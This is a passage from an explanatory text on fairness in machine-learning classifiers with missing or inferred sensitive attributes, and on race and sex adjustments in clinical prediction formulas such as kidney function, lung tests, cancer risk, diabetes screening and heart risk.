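The systems come in three forms. A *minimal* system lets people report all of their attributes or none, while a *flat* system lets them report any combination. A *sequential* system asks for one attribute at a time and shows the gain from answering the next question.

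To build a flat or sequential system, the developers train a pool of models, including one for each group that people could report. They assign the best model in the pool to each possible set of answers. They then use held-out data to remove any question whose answer does not reliably improve predictions, so the hospital does not collect information it cannot use.

The order of the questions affects what patients understand. In data on deaths in intensive care, a flat system showed HIV-positive patients a gain of 3.7 percentage points for reporting HIV status, and 16.7 points for reporting both HIV status and an age of 30 or over. The 3.7 points are an average over all ages, so a patient who subtracted them from 16.7 would wrongly conclude that reporting age adds 13 points. The sequential system showed that, after reporting HIV status, patients aged 30 or over would gain 21.5 points by adding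 their age and younger patients would gain nothing.

Joren and colleagues tested logistic regressions on six clinical data sets. The table shows test error and the share of attributes that the sequential system requested.

| Data | All attributes required | Minimal system | Sequential system | Attributes requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 58% |
| Cardiogenic shock (eICU) | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 83% |
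| Cardiogenic shock (MIMIC) | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 92% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 58% |
| Intensive care (SAPS) | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 75% |

The large improvements are mostly not due to letting people withhold the attribute. The minimal system adds only that option, and it changed the error rate by at most 0.2 points. The sequential system also had more models to choose from, including separate ones for each group. The two conditions also did not always hold on new patients. In the MIMIC data, one group still did significantly worse than with the pooled classifier.

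The experiments also assumed that people report an attribute whenever doing so helps them, and no patients took part. Real patients may decline for other reasons. If those who decline differ from those who answer, the data collected after launch will be unrepresentative, and the hospital can't simply use that data to retrain the models or update the gains it displays. Joren and colleagues suggest separately asking people to volunteer information for monitoring the system.

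People may need a fairly detailed explanation to make that choice. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) studied attitudes to fairness monitoring by multi-party computation, which computes joint results without pooling everyone's raw data in one place. Participants who ranked the features of such a scheme in the abstract tended to put privacy first, but their choices between concrete scenarios did not match those rankings. The study recommends explaining how a scheme protects data as well as stating that it does.

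Withholding the attribute does not always protect privacy either. In the intensive care example, an HIV-positive patient who skips the age question is probably under 30, because older patients have a strong reason to answer.

### Filling in the blank

A hospital could guess a missing attribute from similar patients, a method called imputation. Joren and colleagues found that this significantly harmed at least one group on five of the six data sets they tested. On the intensive care data, one model's error rate rose from 20.7% with the reported attributes to 29.4% with guessed ones, compared with about 22% for the pooled classifier. Even a correct guess can harm patients who had good reason not to answer, because it sends them back to the model they were avoiding. The pooled classifier is therefore the better default for people who do not answer.

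### Using a probability instead of a group

More careful methods avoid committing to a guess and use the estimated probability that someone belongs to a group. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives the best rules with and without the attribute side by side. For demographic parity, the rule accepts a person if

with the attribute: p(x, a) − c − λ(a − b) > 0;
without it: p(x) − c − λ(q(x) − b) > 0.

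Here a is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, q(x) is the estimated probability that a is 1, c is the ordinary threshold, λ is the weight on fairness and b is a constant. Without the attribute, the correction for group membership becomes less precise, and the estimate of the outcome, p(x), can no longer account for features that predict the outcome differently in different groups.

*Post-hoc bias scoring* applies this idea to a classifier that already exists. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, give every decision a score for how much reversing it would reduce the gap between groups, relative to the accuracy lost:

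bias score = ± [P(A = a | x) / P(A = a) − P(A = b | x) / P(A = b)] / confidence.

The sign is positive for an acceptance and negative for a rejection. Confidence is twice the probability that the decision is right, minus 1. For demographic parity, the method reverses every decision whose score is above a threshold.

For example, suppose a university accepts men (group a) more often than women, and half of its applicants are women. The figures are invented.

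| Decision | Probability it is right | Estimated group | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 55% | 80% likely a man | 12 |
| Accept | 90% | 95% likely a man | 2.25 |
| Reject | 55% | 80% likely a woman | 12 |

With a threshold of 5, the method rejects the first applicant and accepts the third. If the first applicant is actually a woman, she loses her place because of a method meant to help women, as women with short hair did in the hiring simulation.

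Chen and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with six combinations of target and sensitive attribute. Limiting the equalized-odds gap to 10 percentage points lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.3 points. With a limit of 1 point, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 5.1 points, and the gap on the test images was still 1.7 to 4 points.

Hardt and colleagues' method, which used the true attribute, lost 3.9 to 10.6 points. The difference must come from the methods themselves, because the best rule that knows the group can always ignore it, and so can't do worse than a rule that guesses. On COMPAS, with only 5,278 people, bias scoring did worse than a method that used the true attribute, and the gap on test data far exceeded the limit.

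In theory, poor guesses about group membership reduce accuracy. The limit on the gap still holds approximately for people's true groups, because developers choose the threshold on validation data that include those groups. The bound on the extra loss grows with the square root of the average error in the estimated probabilities.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in their software toolkit, *OxonFair*. They estimate each person's group, then set a threshold for each estimated group while measuring fairness between the true groups. They compare this approach with both domain-based training methods on CelebA attributes that depend on gender.

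| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 26.4 points |
| Domain discriminative | 86.6% | 21.9 points |
| Domain-independent | 85.6% | 6.5 points |
| Thresholds by inferred group | 85.8% | 3.9 points |

For neural networks, the toolkit can merge the group estimate and the thresholds into a single output layer. The merged network looks like an ordinary group-blind classifier, but its decisions still depend on a guess about each person's gender. An auditor who checked only for a group input or output would miss this dependence.

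Delaney and colleagues found no reliable improvement on text data when they replaced inferred group labels with true ones. They suspect that a shortage of positive examples mattered more than errors in the inferred labels.

### When predicted groups are good enough

A November 2026 study, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested predicted groups. It used prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and set a separate threshold for each group. A simple classifier trained on an image network's features predicted the attribute, which was the background in Waterbirds and the label "male" in CelebA. The study then measured coverage for the true groups.

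In 30 of 34 combinations of data set, network and training method, using predicted groups instead of true groups changed the worst group's coverage by no more than 2 percentage points. The largest change was 5.1 points. With another way of scoring the labels, the change exceeded 2 points in nine of the 34 combinations.

An accurate group predictor did not guarantee success. One network predicted the CelebA attribute with an AUC of 0.999, yet one of its four training methods missed the margin. The least accurate predictor, with an AUC of 0.945, had no misses. This can happen because the two kinds of error have different effects. Someone from the minority group who gets the majority's threshold is less likely to have the right label on their list, while the reverse mistake only makes the list longer. Developers therefore need to test the final predictions on people whose true group they know.

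### Auditing with guessed groups

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding is the standard method US lenders use to estimate applicants' race when checking their models. It combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live. Suppose an applicant's surname makes them equally likely to be Black or White, and their neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of the country's Black residents as of its White residents. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then 80%.

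*STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% for this method on Florida voters. It also cites research on small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

An audit that guesses people's race can understate the gap between groups even when most of the guesses are right. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, prove that the measured result for each guessed group is a mixture of the results for the true groups. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,200 on average for car insurance and White drivers pay $1,000. An audit labels a tenth of drivers Black and the rest White, but 30% of those labelled Black are White, and 5% of those labelled White are Black. The labels are right for 92.5% of drivers, yet the averages by label are $1,140 and $1,010, so the audit finds a gap of $130 instead of $200.

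Errors in guessed race can also exaggerate a gap. Using North Carolina voters' self-reported race and local insurance premiums, Xin and colleagues found that these errors varied with an area's racial composition and economic conditions, which were also related to premiums. A lender therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

### Wrong labels in the training data

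A fairness method can also learn the wrong correction from inaccurate records. *FairSplit* (2026) compares blank and wrong labels on CelebA, using a method that needs the sensitive attribute only in training. Ordinary training left a 52.8-point gap in positive prediction rates. The table shows the gap after applying the method.

| Share of training labels affected | Blank | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 points | 28.3 points |
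| 30% | 28.0 points | 53.1 points |
| 50% | 36.7 points | 54.0 points |

The method still removed almost half of the gap when 30% of labels were blank, but it no longer helped when 30% were wrong. A hospital may therefore do better to treat doubtful entries as blank than to keep them. However, the experiment removed labels at random, and real blanks may be concentrated among certain patients.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) includes people with a missing attribute in every fairness check that needs only their known attributes. For example, someone whose marital status is unknown still counts in comparisons by sex.

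Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when errors in the training labels are safe for the method of Hardt and colleagues, assuming that the attribute is correct at prediction time. Random errors make the groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects too little but still in the right direction. The bias cannot increase if two conditions hold:

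1. Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group label are unrelated to the classifier's predictions.
2. The labelling error rates of the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither reaches 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, but a lender that uses addresses both to guess race and to predict default will probably violate the first. Awasthi and colleagues show that even a moderate violation can increase the bias.

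Other methods explicitly account for errors in the recorded attribute. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) handles several attributes with more than two categories each, as well as errors in future records. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers on four data sets while adding errors to recorded sex. The four that performed consistently well included one designed for such errors and one that never used sex. The best classifier varied between data sets, so a developer with unreliable records should compare several methods, including one that does not need the attribute.

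### Inferring or asking

Inferring the attribute covers people who would not answer a question about it, and it lets an institution look for gaps between racial groups where it may not ask about race. But it assigns a sensitive label to people who never agreed to provide one and who usually can't see or correct it. The label may also measure something other than identity. In CelebA, "male" is a stranger's judgement of a photograph, so a network that predicts it perfectly has not learned how the people in the photographs describe themselves.

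*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* restricts the use of its own method for these reasons. The researchers recommend predicted groups only if the institution already lawfully holds the attribute, or if the predictions are used only to audit its own system and never affect a decision about a person. If the predicted label would be stored, disclosed or used to determine how the system treats someone, they reject predicted groups and would use true groups, with the attribute obtained by consent. They also warn that data-protection law may prohibit the inference however accurate it is.

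These restrictions rule out most situations where predicted groups would be convenient. An institution that lacks the attribute may use predictions only for auditing, and one that lawfully holds it for everyone rarely needs to predict it. The restrictions are reasonable for a hospital, which can usually ask patients for the attribute and use the pooled classifier for those who decline.

By the same standard, domain discriminative training would need patients' consent, because its estimate of the group affects every prediction, even if nobody stores the estimate. Developers who build a group estimate into the calculation have chosen to use it and can tell patients so, whereas an ordinary X-ray network may pick up a patient's sex without anyone intending it. For patients who object, the hospital could use the pooled classifier or a domain-independent network with summed scores, neither of which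 explicitly estimates the group.

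## Race and sex in clinical prediction

Doctors used race and sex in prediction formulas long before anyone proposed decoupled classifiers. Most of these formulas add or multiply by a fixed amount for the patient's group, so they are not decoupled. Doctors call this adjustment *race correction* when the group is racial. The formulas are still worth studying because hospitals have used these adjustments, withdrawn them and measured the results.

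Many of the withdrawals are recent. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

### The critique and the reply

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, listed 13 tools that adjust for race. The table shows five of them.

| What the tool predicts | Effect of the race term |
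|---|---|
| Death in hospital from heart failure | Adds 3 points of risk for patients who are not Black |
| Death after heart bypass surgery | Raises a low-risk patient's estimate from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient is Black |
| Kidney stones | Adds 3 of 13 possible points for patients who are not Black |
| Bone fractures | Multiplies women's risk by 0.43 if Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic |
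| Successful vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lowers the estimated chance for Black and Hispanic women |

Vyas and colleagues worry that a low estimate of heart failure risk could lead doctors to withhold specialist care from a Black patient, and that a high estimate of surgical risk could lead them to decide against an operation. Some developers never explained why race should matter. For kidney stones, a later study found that race was not predictive.

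They ask whether robust evidence supports any given race correction, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the racial difference, and whether using the correction would relieve or worsen health inequities. They think genetic differences between races could justify a correction but are very unlikely to explain most of these gaps. In their view, race more often stands in for the effects of racism, such as chronic stress.

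In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski rejects the demand for a mechanism linking race to disease. He treats race as one more fact that may help to predict disease, like a family history of breast cancer. He argues that a doctor who wants the best decision for the patient needs an accurate probability, regardless of why race is predictive.

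Manski is right that a prediction can be accurate without an explanation, but the cause matters in practice because the recorded outcome may itself depend on race. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a tool that treated patients' use of health care as a measure of how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had received less care for the same illness. Giving the tool each patient's race would only have helped it predict Black patients' lower use of care more precisely.

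### Kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is cumbersome, so laboratories use formulas to estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had higher average creatinine levels than White participants. The developers suggested this was because Black people have more muscle, but later analyses have cast doubt on that claim.

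The most widely used formula, published in 2009, multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. In July 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider this adjustment. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force worked for ten months and recommended that all US laboratories switch to a new equation, which researchers had refitted without race. The table applies the published equations to 60-year-olds with a creatinine level of 2.0 mg/dL.

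| Equation | Black man | Other man | Black woman | Other woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 41 | 35 | 31 | 26 |
| 2021 | 38 | 38 | 28 | 28 |

The refitted equation's estimate falls between the two old ones, so results also changed for patients who aren't Black. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* applied both equations to a national health survey from 2017–2018. Under the new equation, the share of Black adults with low kidney function rose from 6.8% to 9.7%, and the share of White adults fell from 8.5% to 6.4%.

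Which equation is more accurate depends on the group and the study. A meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, reports that race-specific creatinine equations tended to overestimate kidney function in Black people. The largest underestimate for Black people, 12.3 units on average, came from using the 2009 equation without its race factor. A hospital that wants to stop using race should therefore refit its equation instead of just deleting the race factor. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that even the refitted equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others.

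An estimate of kidney function that is too high may delay a referral to a specialist, and one that is too low may lead to unnecessary treatment or too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys remove. Dosing was slower to change than diagnosis. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations were still calling for race-free estimates in medication decisions. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

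Measuring cystatin C, a protein in the blood, could make much of the dispute unnecessary. Its level depends less on muscle mass than creatinine's does, so developers have less reason to use race as a proxy for muscle mass.

### Waiting for a kidney

The race factor mattered most for transplants. US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time once their estimated GFR falls to 20. The factor of 1.159 raised a Black patient's estimate from 20 to 23, so the unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17 before waiting time could start. For a patient losing two units a year, that is a delay of about 16 months.

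The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new registrations from mid-2022. That did not help Black patients who were already on the waiting list. Since January 2023, hospitals have had to look for old test results showing that a Black patient would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula, and OPTN backdates the patient's waiting time to the date of that test.

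Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* summarises a national study published in March 2026. More than 21,000 Black candidates had their waiting times corrected. The median correction was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

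Consistent with this, an earlier official comparison (OPTN, 2024) reports that Black candidates' chance of a transplant within a year of registration rose by 3.2 percentage points. Among transplants to Black recipients, the share that took place before the recipient started dialysis rose by 3.5 points. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the policy's effect from that of other changes, and deaths on the waiting list fell for every group.

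Backdating reorders the waiting list without adding kidneys, so some of the transplants that Black candidates gained would otherwise have gone to other patients, who had moved ahead of them because of the old formula.

Although the new formula does not use race, the remedy depends on both race and good records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a transplant centre where 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction but only 109 received one. The centre lacked the laboratory results it needed for 104 others, and some of the rest had already received a kidney, left the list or died. A patient whose record gives the wrong race could also miss the correction.

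### Lung function

A lung test compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. US machines have traditionally lowered the expected amount by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients. Suppose a man blows out 3.1 litres and the expected amount is 4.0 litres, so his result is 78%. If the machine lowers the expected amount by 12% because he is Black, his result becomes 88%, which may look normal.

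The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral lung-function equations in 2023. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimated that adopting them throughout the United States would move about 12.5 million people into or out of the category of impaired breathing. For one broad type of impairment, diagnoses would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people.

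Race-neutral lung function equations rate Black patients as less healthy than the old equations did, which can help or hurt them depending on the decision. Some jobs require a minimum lung capacity, and the change could affect eligibility for about 2.3 million people, disqualifying some Black applicants who would have qualified under the old equations. But a less healthy rating can also increase disability compensation. Diao and colleagues estimated that annual payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

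Both kinds of equation predicted symptoms, later disease and death about equally well, so accuracy does not settle which to use. The disagreement is over what counts as healthy. If Black people's lower average lung volumes are partly due to pollution or poverty in childhood, a race-specific standard makes that damage look normal. But a single standard labels healthy people as ill if the lower volumes are due to harmless differences in body proportions. A fixed percentage for each race cannot show which explanation applies to a particular patient.

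Hospitals have been slow to remove race from lung tests. Philadelphia-area health systems had done so by late 2024, according to DELCO.Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). The Digital Medicine Society reports that in another programme, which it helped run to remove race from clinical tools, five of the eight institutions that chose lung tests were still planning the change that year.

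### Cancer risk and unreliable records

For some cancers, leaving race out of the prediction makes Black patients look healthier, as including it did with the kidney formula. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants developed the cancer more often than White participants, but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9%, compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know their family history.

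In a study by Zink and colleagues, family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. A race-blind model had to give family history a single weight, so it lowered predicted risk too much for Black participants without one. When the researchers added race and let the weight on family history differ by race, the share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The new model ranked Black participants by risk barely better than the old one, with an AUC of 0.611 instead of 0.608, so most of the benefit came from better calibration between the groups.

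Zink and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to under-reporting, but under-reporting alone probably cannot explain it. Suppose 10% of Black participants had a family history, only 6% reported it, and it raised their risk by 74%. Those who failed to report it would make up about 4% of the participants recorded as having none. They would raise that group's average risk by only about 3%, so family history would still appear to raise risk by roughly 69%. Some participants may also have wrongly reported a relative's cancer, or family history may matter less when other risks are high. Including race improves the prediction in any of these cases, but better interviews would make race unnecessary only if poor records are the cause.

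*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* predicted advanced growths in the bowel with separate models for Black and White patients. The models shared only two predictors, and family history appeared only in the model for White patients. This fits the pattern, although automatic selection can also pick different predictors by chance.

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 4,230 patients would have their cancer return within three years of surgery. One model ignored race, another included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage, and a third design was truly decoupled, with a separate model for each racial group. Patients with a predicted risk above 5% would get closer follow-up.

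The table shows the share of recurrences each design misses and its *net benefit*, the percentage of the greatest possible benefit it achieves. At a threshold of 5%, this measure counts a missed recurrence as 19 times as bad as unnecessary follow-up.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Missed, race added | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
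| Missed, separate models | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Net benefit, race added | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Net benefit, separate models | 61.1 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Net benefit, closer follow-up for everyone | 50.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Separate models for each racial group nearly equalised the share of recurrences missed, but mostly by missing more among White patients. In all four groups, they had a lower net benefit than the model without race and ranked patients less well, probably because there was too little data. The Asian and Pacific Islander group had 490 patients, about 60 of whom had a recurrence, which is very few for a model with this many predictors.

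Adding race to a shared model worked better for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved predictions for minority patients, but in their results for Black patients, calibration improved while ranking and net benefit became slightly worse. The numbers are also small, and the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% in the last column is about five patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have been better than using any of the models.

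*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, a December 2025 study, found that including race gave the best calibration in every group. The model with race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who would.

### How many decisions change

A large improvement in predictions may affect few patients. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used survey data on about 18,000 US adults. When a model based on age and body-mass index predicted a 1% risk of diabetes, the true rate among Asian patients was about 2%. Gaps between predicted and true rates remained after the researchers added family history, waist size, income, health insurance and several other factors.

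Current guidance recommends screening patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. Adding race to the model left the recommendation unchanged for 97% of Black, 96% of Hispanic, 93% of White and 84% of Asian patients. The patients whose recommendation changed were mostly close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening are nearly equal.

If screening costs $100, including the patient's time, and detecting diabetes is worth $7,000, the expected benefit of screening a patient with a 2% risk is $140. That patient therefore loses $40 on average when a model wrongly advises against screening. Coots and colleagues estimated that using race gains about $1.50 per person over the whole population. The gain was nearly $8 for Asian patients and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic patients.

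In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for three other decisions. In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has or would develop the disease, before subtracting costs.

| Decision | Same advice with and without race | Benefit per 10,000 people, without race | Added by using race |
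|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Using race brings a much larger benefit when treatment is scarce. A patient exactly at the usual statin threshold of 7.5% risk gains nothing on balance from taking statins. If a shortage limited statins to people with a risk above 12%, a patient wrongly left just below the cutoff would lose 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 hundredths of a unit. Using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, compared with at most 17 per 10,000 in any group under the usual thresholds.

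The analysis assumes that the formulas with race are correct and derives the race-blind estimates by averaging their predictions over the racial groups. Under this assumption, using race cannot make decisions worse on average. But when Khor and colleagues checked predictions against actual recurrences, using race did make decisions worse for some groups.

These results suggest that an institution can often drop race from a screening tool while losing little, if patients object to or distrust its use. The argument is weaker for Asian patients at risk of diabetes, because dropping race would change the advice given to one in six of them. It is weaker still for rationing, where developers should compare the formula with and without race before choosing a version.

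### Heart disease and the case of sex

The pooled cohort equations, the main US heart-risk formula of the past decade, were fully decoupled, with separate equations for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. Doctors used them from 2013 to decide who should take statins. In March 2026, US cardiology guidelines replaced them with PREVENT, which drops race but still has separate equations for women and men.

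Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by the physician LaShyra Nolen, welcomes the change and suggests that removing race made the science more accurate. PREVENT may well be more accurate, but its developers changed much more than race. They used data on 6 million patients instead of studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990, and they added inputs such as kidney health and the patient's zip code.

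*Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information* (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of race. It refitted the old equations without race, and they ranked patients about as well as before but were less well calibrated. The researchers also replaced the blood pressure reading with a yes-or-no entry for high blood pressure, so the results don't show the effect of removing race alone.

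Sex-specific equations have met far less objection, though sex has a large effect on many formulas. The 2009 kidney equation multiplies women's estimates by 1.018 and also scales creatinine differently for them. Vyas and colleagues describe the race factor as larger than the sex factor, which is misleading because it leaves out the creatinine scaling. In the earlier table, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than a man's with the same test result. The 2021 equation removed a racial difference of 16% but kept this larger difference between women and men.

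Part of the reason is that sex more often passes the tests that Vyas and colleagues set for race. Women have less muscle than men on average, so the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman, and hormones plausibly explain some differences in heart disease. Hospitals also record sex more reliably than race. Doctors rarely have to guess a patient's sex, whereas Nolen describes guessing a patient's race, or awkwardly asking for it, to use the old heart calculator. Each sex usually makes up about half of the data, which is enough to fit a separate equation. The kidney formula's race factor also delayed transplants for Black patients, who already had higher rates of kidney failure, and few sex terms so obviously harm one group.

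A sex-specific formula can still be unfair. The old heart equations were less accurate for women even though women had separate versions. If doctors miss heart disease more often in women, an equation fitted to women's diagnoses will reproduce that error.

Two sex categories also do not fit every patient. A transgender man who takes testosterone may have gained muscle, so neither the male nor the female equation for kidney function clearly applies to him. Here too, measuring cystatin C helps more than refining the categories, because the standard equation for it lowers a woman's estimate by only about 7%.
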